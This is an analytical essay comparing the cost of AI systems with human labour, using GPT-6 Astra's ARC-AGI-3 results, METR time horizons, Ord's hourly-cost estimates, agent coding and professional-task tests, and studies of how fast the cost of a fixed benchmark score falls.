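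The score does not depend on how long a system thinks. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a study of systems that play these games, points out that only actions, not internal computation, reduce the score. A system could work through a thousand possible moves before making one, and ARC Prize would count a single action. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that computation, time and risk are also resources, but treats the action count as a summary of them all. ARC Prize reports the cost of a run separately.

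### GPT-6 Astra's two sets of results

ARC Prize tested Astra on the 55 semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, using two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. Dividing ARC Prize's costs by 55 gives the cost per game:

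| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: total cost (per game) | Adapter: score | Adapter: total cost (per game) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 ($475) | 98.6% | $17,332 ($315) |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 ($678) | 98.4% | $18,147 ($330) |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 ($740) | 99.9% | $18,817 ($342) |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 ($874) | 98.4% | $19,285 ($351) |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 ($694) | 98.0% | $21,298 ($387) |
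| None | 35.2% | $49,791 ($905) | 96.7% | $23,457 ($426) |

All twelve runs exceeded ARC Prize's $10,000 limit.

In the Provider Adapter harness, each increase in reasoning effort made the run cheaper, and the total cost fell by about a quarter from no reasoning to the maximum. The pattern was less regular in the Standard harness, but maximum effort was again cheapest and also gave the best score. With o3-preview, by contrast, a higher score meant a much larger bill. A likely explanation is that a model that reasons more before each move needs fewer moves, and so makes fewer requests in which it must reread the game state. Failure is also expensive, because a system that doesn't understand a level keeps running up charges until ARC Prize stops it. An earlier Anthropic model cost more than $10,000 to run, or over $180 per game, and scored just 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus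 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*.

The harness mattered more than the effort setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. On games that Astra solved at the same effort in both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster, probably because Astra loses most of its reasoning after every move in the Standard harness and has to work things out again.

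People disagree about which of the two scores represents Astra. OpenAI raised the same issue in July, when it got its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 38.3% with these features after ARC Prize had measured 7.8% without them. In response, Chollet accepted general settings that are available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3, as long as "the settings and the cost are clearly reported" (quoted in The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

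The Provider Adapter result passes that test, but it isn't comparable with other models' Standard scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which come from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. The 99.9% is the relevant score for judging whether an AI system can play these games, because a harness is part of a system and developers could use the same features.

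That run must have solved every game, so its cost per success was $342. Even in a ten-level game, the longest in the public set, missing only the last level would lower the game's score by at least 18 points and the average of the 55 games by 0.3 of a point. We can't work out the cost per success of the 62.7% run from its score, because a system could in principle score up to 71% on six-level games without finishing any, or much less while finishing them all slowly. We know only that the cost was at least $475 per solved game.

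To compare how many actions Astra and people needed, ARC Prize used Astra's maximum-effort run in the Provider Adapter harness, not the run that scored 99.9%. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model works out the rules of a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected that even an AI system that solved the games would need to explore much more than a person.

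### What people cost on the same games

The people in the comparison were members of the public who came to a testing centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes and tried about nine games each. ARC Prize paid them $115 per session and $5 for each game they completed, according to its post on Astra. Its other accounts give slightly higher fees, with $115 to $140 in *ARC-AGI-3* and about $130 in *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. In the post, ARC Prize divides $115 by nine to get $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses.

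Astra's $342 is about ten times the estimated cost of a human success. People cost $12.78 per attempt, plus a $5 bonus for each success. If they succeeded 42% of the time, as in the public games, each success cost $12.78 ÷ 0.42 + $5, or about $35. Dividing Astra's cost by the $12.78 for a single attempt gives a ratio of 27, which overstates the gap because most human attempts failed.

The cost per solved game for people may be higher. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 2,893 attempts by 486 participants, or about six each rather than nine. If each participant came once and received $140, a solved game cost about $60, and Astra cost just under six times as much.

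We also can't be sure that people's success rate on the public games applies to the semi-private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder for people and AI, but according to ARC Prize's testing policy, the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. Chollet wrote on the forum Hacker News that two to eight out of ten people solved each game, usually five or more. That would put the cost a little below $35 for most games.

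People cost much less than Astra even on the hardest public games. Only 2 of 14 people solved the game bp35, so each success there cost about $95. Astra's $342 would be the better price only if fewer than one person in 26 succeeded. ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two people solved it, usually out of about ten, so the test is unlikely to contain any game like that. This rule favours people, and a test made up of tasks that most people fail could easily have favoured Astra.

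### Which person, and which costs?

The testers' pay is not the going rate for playing simple games, because ARC Prize had to pay enough to bring them to a testing centre. Even without bonuses, they earned $115 for 90 minutes, or about $77 an hour, although Chollet wrote that many of them were unemployed or under-employed.

The recorded playing time gives a lower estimate of what people cost. They spent about 9 minutes on an average attempt and succeeded 42% of the time, so each solved game took about 21 minutes of play. At $20 an hour that comes to $7, and Astra cost nearly 50 times as much. People would have had to charge about $980 an hour to cost as much as Astra.

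The price of Astra is just as adjustable. ARC Prize uses the retail price, which may be well above or below what OpenAI spends to run the model. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same discount for text the model had already processed. At Sol's prices, the run that scored 99.9% would have cost $137 per game for the same work. That is still two to four times what ARC Prize paid people per solved game, but OpenAI could close most of the original gap just by changing its prices.

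Neither side of the comparison includes the cost of learning. OpenAI spent money training Astra before it played any games, and the testers had years of schooling. The training cost per task depends on how much people use the model. Suppose training cost $100 million. That would add 10 cents to each of a billion tasks, but $1.8 million to each of these 55 games if Astra did nothing else. The training is already done, so it matters to a customer choosing between Astra and a person today only to the extent that OpenAI recovers the cost through its prices. For a company deciding whether to develop a system for one narrow job, training could be the largest cost.

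How soon an answer arrives also affects how much a customer will pay for it. The median successful human attempt took about 8 minutes, but ARC Prize's post doesn't include Astra's time per game, only how much faster one harness was than the other. A customer who needs an answer in the middle of the night might pay ten times a person's daytime rate, so an AI system can be commercially useful even if it costs more than a person.

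ARC Prize also compared energy costs, arguing that most of the testers' fee pays for their time and that the energy their brains use is a closer equivalent to the cost of running an AI system. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours over 90 minutes. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents per session, or less than a tenth of a cent per game. On this basis, Astra cost about half a million times as much as a person.

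The comparison is lopsided because it sets OpenAI's retail price, which has to cover chips, buildings and staff as well as power, against only the price of the electricity a human brain uses. A fair comparison of energy would require knowing how much electricity Astra's runs consumed. Even that would be little help in judging human-cost parity, since hiring a person costs more than the electricity their brain uses.

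### Human parity and AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. It also quotes Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, as saying that Astra had beaten the human baseline for actions on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". ARC Prize also wrote in its own post that Astra matched and surpassed people by this measure. Neither claim covers cost, on which Astra was far from parity with people.

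At the launch, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a top score would not prove AGI, and it pointed out that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. TNW quotes Knoop as saying that there was not yet enough evidence to call Astra AGI.

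ARC Prize could have cited cost as a reason but did not. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and on its leaderboard it describes intelligence as solving problems with minimal resources. If those resources include money or computation, a system that costs roughly six to ten times as much as a person falls short of these definitions even on the games it has mastered.

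The result also undermines ARC Prize's decision to use the number of actions as a measure of every kind of efficiency. Astra needed about half as many actions as people did but cost far more. Someone who said before September 2026 that no AI system could learn these games as efficiently as a person was wrong if they meant the number of actions, but Astra's results gave them no reason to change their mind if they meant cost.

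## Do agents stay affordable as tasks get longer?

People typically finish a game of ARC-AGI-3 in about eight minutes, but many claims about what AI cannot do concern work that takes hours or days. The usual measure of progress on such work is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, reported in 2025 that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Whether this trend means agents will soon take over week-long jobs depends on what the agents cost, which METR's headline figures don't include.

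### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. In one task, which took people 56 minutes, the agent works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as each task's length. Each agent attempted every task about eight times.

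For each agent, they fitted the curve

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length and *β* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. This happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the agent's 50% horizon. The researchers put o3's at about 110 minutes. Its 80% horizon would be much shorter, since models' 80% horizons were only a quarter to a sixth as long as their 50% horizons.

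According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who pays for a few more attempts therefore gains mainly on the tasks with mixed results.

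The formula doesn't limit spending. METR gives models enough tokens for their success rate to stop rising, and checks after each evaluation that the model had enough. When Toby Ord asked for the cost data, METR explained that it wants to find the best performance a model can reach, whatever the cost. To be sure performance has levelled off, METR often lets a model run well past that point, so the total cost can be many times what the model needed to reach that performance.

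A headline horizon is therefore a claim about what is possible. A METR finding that a model has a two-hour horizon refutes the claim that no AI agent can do two-hour programming tasks, but customers still don't know whether such a task would cost them $5 or $5,000. Other horizons are measured with a budget. AISI capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens in a recent set of tests because, as METR (2026) notes, they would otherwise have succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

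### Ord's hourly cost

Ord tried to work out the missing prices in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He noted that in seven years models had grown about 4,000 times larger and come to generate about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. Developers had also made models much more efficient, so he couldn't tell from these figures alone what had happened to costs. If agents could do tasks three times as long each year at three times the cost, they would stay equally competitive with people. If costs rose faster than that, METR's trend would come to show what agents can do regardless of whether anyone can afford to use them, as Formula 1 does for cars.

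Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its 50% horizon, divided by the time a person would need for that task. If a model has a two-hour horizon and completing a two-hour task costs $30, its hourly cost is $15, even if the model finishes in ten minutes.

He took his figures from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It plots the horizon each model reaches against the amount spent, with both axes logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1. Human workers stay close to one of these lines, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Each model's curve rises steeply and then flattens.

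Ord found the cheapest line that touches each model's curve. He called the point where they touch the "sweet spot", because the model's hourly cost is lowest there. Beyond it, spending 1% more lengthens the horizon by less than 1%. He also marked a saturation point, where it takes 10% more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1%, though he called this threshold somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Point on the curve | Hourly cost |
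|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | cheapest | $120 |
| o3 | cheapest | $40 |
| o3 | full horizon, 1.5 hours | $350 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 |
| Grok 4, an xAI model | cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of its plateau | $13 |

At these rates, reaching a 45-minute horizon with GPT-5 would cost about $10, and reaching a two-hour horizon would cost $240. The cost grows about 25-fold while the horizon grows 2.7-fold. At two hours, GPT-5 costs as much as the engineer but, as Ord pointed out, fails half the time.

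Ord also found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at the saturation point. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that practical use of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

### How much do these figures show?

Ord himself warned against relying on the finding that OpenAI's models cost as much as people, because METR seemed to have estimated their costs from o1's prices. He thought the true costs might be several times lower. If they were four times lower, o3 would cost about $88 an hour at its full horizon and GPT-5 $30 at two hours, both less than the engineer.

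Ord's comparison also covered only a few models and didn't plot hourly cost against release date. Some models didn't submit answers until their budgets had almost run out, which made their curves jump at the end and obscured where they levelled off. Ord found a similar relationship between horizon and number of tokens in a later METR chart with more models, but the OpenAI models stood out less there.

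The method probably also overstates what an agent spends on a typical task near its horizon. METR's chart shows the horizon a model reaches when every task has the same spending cap, and that horizon is fitted to all the tasks, including some much longer than the horizon itself. Suppose a model finishes most two-hour tasks for $5 but needs up to $100 for the four-hour tasks it can solve. Raising the cap to $100 lets it finish those four-hour tasks, which might lengthen the fitted horizon from 90 minutes to two hours. Dividing the cap by the horizon then gives $50 an hour, although the model finishes most two-hour tasks for $2.50 an hour.

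The human rate of $120 an hour leaves out failed attempts. Kwa and colleagues collected 558 human attempts at their longer tasks, and only 286 succeeded. They calculated a horizon for these people in the same way as for the models and got about 1.5 hours, although the people could be paid for up to eight hours per task. The researchers thought this was too low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early on hard tasks and move to easier ones. Still, someone who hired these contractors by the hour would have paid for many failures too.

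### Bigger tasks or worse value?

Agents can cost more per task and still be as competitive with human workers as before. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, separates two reasons the cost may rise. Agents may be doing larger tasks, or they may be spending more relative to what a person would cost. If an agent spends $5 on a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour, and $40 on a task that takes the engineer eight hours, it costs one twenty-fourth as much as the engineer on both. The post argues that most progress in 2025 probably came from agents doing larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost.

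Ord's hourly cost already accounts for the size of the task, so he and Redwood Research disagree mainly about the facts. Redwood Research drew its curves from invented data to illustrate what it expected, while Ord had a few real curves with doubtful prices. A reader of the Redwood post suggested testing the question directly by checking whether the cost of agents' runs doubles faster than their horizons do.

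Such a test might still be hard to interpret, because difficulty for AI does not rise steadily with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly increased between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If harder tasks need more computation, hourly costs could stay low for tasks of up to about 30 minutes and rise for longer ones. A trend measured at short horizons would then be a poor guide to costs at long ones.

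In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI replied to Ord that every model in his comparison had been among the best available when it came out. It estimated, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, if an agent costs ten times as much as a person when it first manages a task, agents would match the person's price in 12 to 17 months.

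But Epoch AI agreed with Ord about the first customers. Harder tasks often need much longer outputs, which each customer has to pay for. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, reports that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. The hardest task that AI can do may therefore cost more each year even though the price of each task is falling. For example, a task that costs $200 this year might cost $30 next year, while the hardest task that becomes feasible next year costs $400. Ord's argument matters most to a company that wants the $400 task done immediately, while Epoch AI's matters most to a company that can wait for the price to fall.

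A newer model can also cost more on the same tasks. Anthropic charged the same price per token for Claude Sonnet 5 as for Sonnet 4.6, but The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* reports that the average cost per task in Artificial Analysis' tests rose from about $1.20 to $2.29. On two tests of office work, Sonnet 5 took about three times as many rounds of action. It also scored higher, 53 points against 47, so the two costs are not for the same performance. Still, a customer can't predict the bill for long agent tasks from the price list.

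A shortage of computing capacity could also raise prices for the best models. In an analysis of demand, Epoch AI argued that one was likely if current trends continued, especially for agents that have to work with a lot of text at once. It expected access to the best models to become more expensive and most users to move to smaller ones, but it expected those smaller models to soon match today's best.

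### Whose wages?

The answer also depends on whom the agent would replace. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real problems from one of METR's own software projects. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as the people who maintained the project. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At $120 an hour, the fix would cost $10 from the maintainer and $162 from the contractor. An agent that did it for $50 would save money for a company that had to hire an outsider, but it would cost METR more than using its own maintainer.

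METR bases its horizons mostly on how long tasks take people who are new to the material. This makes agents look cheaper than they would to a company whose employees already know the code. Agents also had trouble with one of the easiest jobs for insiders, adding simple comments to ten files. A maintainer needed less than 5 minutes, but none of the models managed it in 30 attempts.

Checking can cost more than the agent. Kwa and colleagues found that maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a submission, which costs $7 at the same wage. If a 5-minute fix took that long to check, even a free agent would have to succeed in more than 70% of its attempts to cost less than the $10 for a maintainer to do the work. Easier fixes were quicker to check, though, so the required success rate might be lower in practice. Checking is also a smaller share of the cost when the job would take a person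 days, provided the result is much easier to check than to produce.

### The budget at which people become cheaper

In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that compares what agents and people achieve with the same amount of money. It applies to work where the result can be better or worse, such as speeding up a program. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

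METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People had cut the training time to about 86 seconds by the time METR started its agents. METR estimated from two regular contributors' accounts of their work that each further 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

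METR then gave agents large budgets and four powerful computers to run experiments on. After more than $10,000 of spending, it estimated expenditure horizons between zero and $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but when METR timed their final programs again, the programs were no faster than the original. The agents had been misled by random variation in the timings. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements. METR estimates that people can achieve an improvement of about 1.2% for $3,000, so even the most successful agents were cheaper than people for only a small part of the work.

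Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and tokens for only a small part. METR thought a better set-up could make the experiments much cheaper, but doubted that this would greatly change the expenditure horizon, because the agents' progress had mostly levelled off. Paying for a second run wouldn't help either if the agent could find only certain kinds of improvement and had already found them.

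The human estimate is rough because it rests mainly on two interviews and an assumed wage. METR checked it by having a language model estimate the effort behind past contributions, and got a similar answer. METR tested agents working without people, and a person using an agent might do better than either alone. The results still fit a pattern METR had seen on earlier tests, in which agents outperform people on small budgets but do worse on large ones. This gives Ord's concern some support from directly measured costs, though on a single problem.

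### Small repairs in real software

Agents can be very cheap on short repairs. *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a test by the news outlet VentureBeat. VentureBeat planted bugs in its program for processing survey responses, which has about 8,400 lines. It wrote five bug reports and gave each of four models three attempts at each report, with up to 70 tool calls per attempt.

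| Model | Successful attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 of 15 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 of 15 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 of 15 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 of 15 | $1 | $0.25 |

An engineer paid $120 an hour earns $8.90 in less than five minutes. But the lowest costs per success came partly from easy work. Three of DeepSeek's four successes were on the simplest bug, which every model fixed every time. No model fixed the hardest bug, in which two errors hid each other, so the number of respondents looked right but the data included the wrong people. Using Fable instead of Opus cost $60 more and produced one more success. In a second round, with up to 100 tool calls per attempt, Opus matched Fable's 10 successes for about $33.

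Checking the fixes could easily reverse the ranking. If an engineer spent five minutes checking each attempt, at a cost of $10, the cost per success would be about $20 for Opus, $24 for Fable, $32 for Kimi and $38 for DeepSeek. However, DeepSeek mostly failed by running out of steps, which is easy to notice. If its failures needed no checking, it would again be the cheapest, at about $10 per success. Opus and Fable more often delivered a finished but incorrect fix, which someone has to catch. The test covered only five bugs in one program, and VentureBeat presented it as a pilot, not a general ranking.

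### Longer professional tasks

Agents look much more expensive on GDPx, a test that the research firm SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, from a Turkish technology site, explains that the tasks cover 11 fields, including chip design, biology, finance, law and software engineering. Agents have up to eight hours per task and have to work in realistic conditions. In finance, for example, they must find what they need among thousands of files. Where possible, each model ran in its own developer's harness. The costs per success below follow from the other two columns:

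| Model | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

Opus solved 1.1 percentage points more of the tasks than Gemini but cost $35 more per task. That is about $3,200 for each additional success, if the small difference between them is real.

Eight hours is the agents' time limit, not the time people need, so these costs can't be compared directly with a person's. Suppose a typical solved task would take a person a full working day, or $960 at $120 an hour. All three models would then be cheaper before checking. But they fail so often that someone would have to check eight to ten attempts for every success. At half an hour per check, Opus would cost about $930 per success, Gemini $700 and Astra almost $1,190, so Astra would cost more than the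 person. The models may also have solved mainly the shorter tasks, which a person could do for less than $960. But lawyers and chip designers often charge more than $120 an hour, which would make the comparison better for the models.

Part of the high cost comes from refusals. According to Tamindir, SemiAnalysis blamed safety filters for lowering the scores of Opus and Astra, and Astra came first when SemiAnalysis left out the three fields where the filters intervened. Customers still pay for blocked attempts, but those attempts don't show whether the model could have done the work. In law, every model scored zero, so cost per success can't be calculated there, and the test doesn't show whether a larger budget would have helped.

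## How quickly does an expensive success become cheap?

A company that won't pay $428 for each GDPx task that Claude Opus 5.5 solves can wait for the price to fall. In January 2025, Ord estimated that it would take about five years for a score like o3-preview's 87.5% to become as cheap as paying a person. OpenAI achieved most of that price drop in one year.

### Calculating the wait

Suppose a system costs *C* per task, a person costs *H*, and the cost of the same performance falls by a factor of *f* every year. After *t* years the system costs *C* ÷ *f*ᵗ, which equals the person's price when

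*t* = log(*C* ÷ *H*) ÷ log *f*

ARC Prize estimated in December 2025 that o3-preview cost $4,560 per puzzle with 1,024 samples, and Chollet thought a person would cost $5. To match the person, the cost had to fall 912-fold. If it falls fourfold each year, that takes log 912 ÷ log 4, or 4.9 years. The table also gives the time needed under ARC Prize's higher estimate of March 2025, and for a person who earns $20 an hour and needs 30 seconds per puzzle.

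| Fall in cost per puzzle | Gap | 4-fold a year | 10-fold a year | 50-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,560 to $5 | 912 | 4.9 years | 3.0 years | 1.7 years |
| $34,200 to $5 | 6,840 | 6.4 years | 3.8 years | 2.3 years |
| $4,560 to $0.17 | about 27,000 | 7.4 years | 4.4 years | 2.6 years |

The wait depends more on how fast prices fall than on the starting price. If the true gap is ten times larger than estimated, the wait grows by 1.7 years when prices fall fourfold a year and by seven months when they fall fiftyfold. Going from a fourfold to a fiftyfold yearly fall cuts every wait in the table by about two thirds.

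### What happened to the cost of o3-preview's score

Ord's essay for Forethought calculated how long it would take for the cost of solving a puzzle to fall from $3,000 to the $3 it would cost to have an untrained person solve it. He used Epoch AI's estimates that better algorithms cut the computation a model needs by a factor of three each year and that computation itself gets 1.4 times cheaper. Together, these would cut costs about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold gap would take about five years to close. On this view, OpenAI had shown early what people would be able to afford in 2030.

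He acknowledged that the threefold estimate was uncertain and came from the cost of training models, which might fall faster or more slowly than the cost of running them. His best guess was that AI systems would take years, but fewer than six, to beat o3-preview's score for what a human would be paid.

Many people told Ord that the price would quickly come down. In April 2025 he replied that it had gone up tenfold, because ARC Prize had switched to using o1-pro's price. He was more impressed by o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which used a thousandth of the computation and, in his view, did break the earlier trend.

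On 11 December 2025, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task, according to a quote on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. ARC Prize described this as an efficiency improvement of about 390 times over o3-preview. The improvement took slightly less than a year, compared with the 4.3 years it would have taken at Ord's rate.

GPT-5.2 Pro still cost more than twice Chollet's $5. But even if costs had then fallen only fourfold a year, they would have reached $5 by about July 2026. By that month, Alberto was reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% at a negligible cost per task. If "negligible" means less than $5, AI systems reached the human price about a year and a half after Ord's forecast. His best guess of less than six years was right, but the five years he calculated was about three times as long as it took.

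The saving didn't come from cheaper tokens. Willison gives GPT-5.2 Pro's price as $168 per million output tokens, about twice the $80 that ARC Prize now assumes for o3-preview. At that price $11.64 buys at most 69,000 output tokens, while o3-preview used 57 million per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro therefore needed over 800 times fewer tokens, and not many more than o3-preview wrote in just one of its 1,024 attempts. (The true number may be higher if the price of a Pro model covers hidden attempts, as one account of o1-pro suggests.)

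The $4,560 therefore seems a poor measure of how hard the puzzles were. If 64 attempts would have given o3-preview most of the gain, as they did in Bay and Yearick's experiment, then dropping unnecessary attempts accounts for a factor of 16 in the later saving, and a better model accounts for only the remaining factor of 24.

The cost of o3-preview's lower score, 75.7% with 6 samples, fell less than people claimed. The website Aigazine compares it with GPT-5.1, which scored 72.8% at $0.674 per task, and reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a 300-fold improvement in one year "nuts". The comparison uses ARC Prize's March 2025 estimate of $200 per task for o3-preview. With the December 2025 estimate of $27, the improvement is 40-fold, and GPT-5.1's score is three points lower. A 40-fold improvement is still ten times Ord's rate, and GPT-5.1 cost about $0.93 per success,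 well below Chollet's price for a person.

### Did the models just practise for the test?

Some of this fall may come from training on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports that AI companies now tune their systems to ARC's logic, and that the test is becoming a target for reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct answers. A model that has practised on thousands of similar puzzles may recognise the kind of rule at once instead of having to search for it. To measure the effect, a developer would have to train two versions of the same model, one with such puzzles and one without.

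The indirect evidence suggests that practice helped. Cognizant's very small model is an extreme example of how specialised training can replace expensive reasoning. Chollet and colleagues also saw Gemini 3 use ARC's colour code without being told about it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on the first two generations of puzzles but only 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness. If its efficiency on the puzzles came entirely from a general ability to work out new rules, more of it should carry over to the games, though they also require exploration and memory.

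But practice can't easily explain the whole fall in cost, because o3-preview had also trained on 300 ARC puzzles. Both models had probably practised, perhaps to different degrees. Using a model better also lowers costs, without further training. According to The Decoder, Poetiq claims that its system, which runs on a freely available OpenAI model, scores over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 for less than a cent per task.

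People who only want ARC puzzles solved have no reason to care why solving them became cheap. But the reason matters for predicting whether a different task will become cheap as quickly, because developers may never train their models on that task.

### The price of a fixed score

The largest study of such price falls is *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), which David Roodman wrote with Luke Emberson for Epoch AI. It covers five tests, three in mathematics and science and two made up of chess and other game puzzles. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For each score, the researchers looked for the cheapest model that could reach it at each date, counting the tokens it used as well as the price per token. At 13-fold a year, a 912-fold gap takes 2.7 years to close. The price of DNA sequencing, which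 fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025, would need 11 years to fall as far.

Roodman and Bye's (2026) summary of their report, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for $0.0004, a 725-fold fall. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains that the 75% is corrected for guessing. It corresponds to 81.25% correct answers.

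The example is far from typical, since the fall works out to about 80-fold a year, six times the study's average. Roodman and Bye also say that OpenAI released o3 on 31 January 2025, but it released o3 in April, and the January date fits o3-mini. Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* reports that OpenAI has cut Luna's price to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. If the $0.0004 figure uses the new price, part of the fall reflects OpenAI's decision to charge less for a model it already had.

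Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on the game puzzles. They fell fastest soon after a model first reached a score, by an average of 66% per quarter (75-fold a year). Two years later, the average decline had slowed to 32% per quarter (4.7-fold a year). This slowdown appeared on three of the five tests. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, although Pplware notes that the study did not test this explanation.

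If the fall in cost slows over time, small gaps close sooner and large gaps close later than they would at a constant rate. Suppose the fall slows steadily from the first rate to the second over two years, then continues at the second rate. A tenfold gap would close in about 7 months, compared with 11 at a constant 13-fold a year. A 912-fold gap would take 2.6 years, almost the same as at the constant rate. A millionfold gap would take about 7 years instead of 5.4, because most of the wait would come after the fast early period.

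The researchers warn that developers may train models specifically for these tests, that a good score isn't the same as useful work, and that real customers don't constantly switch to the cheapest model. Their main data cover only three years. Roodman and Bye say that coarser evidence extends the trend back to 2021, but Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* describes the earlier figures as extrapolations from the shorter trend and outside research.

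### Why other studies report slower falls

Researchers studying the same market can report very different price changes, depending on what they hold constant. Suppose last year's best model cost $10 per million tokens and needed 20,000 tokens to answer a science question, so each answer cost $0.20. A new model answers equally well with 2,000 tokens at $8 per million, or $0.016 per answer. The old model's price hasn't changed. This year's best model also costs $10 per million tokens and answers more questions correctly, but it uses 60,000 tokens per question, so each answer costs $0.60.

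Tracking the old model's price shows no change, while comparing the two equally good models shows a 20% fall in price per token and a 12.5-fold fall in cost per answer. Anyone who always buys the best model has seen the cost per answer triple.

Gundlach and colleagues, who made the last two comparisons, found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a 912-fold gap would close in three to four years. But the cost of running the best models had risen roughly exponentially. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast at a fixed cost as they did overall.

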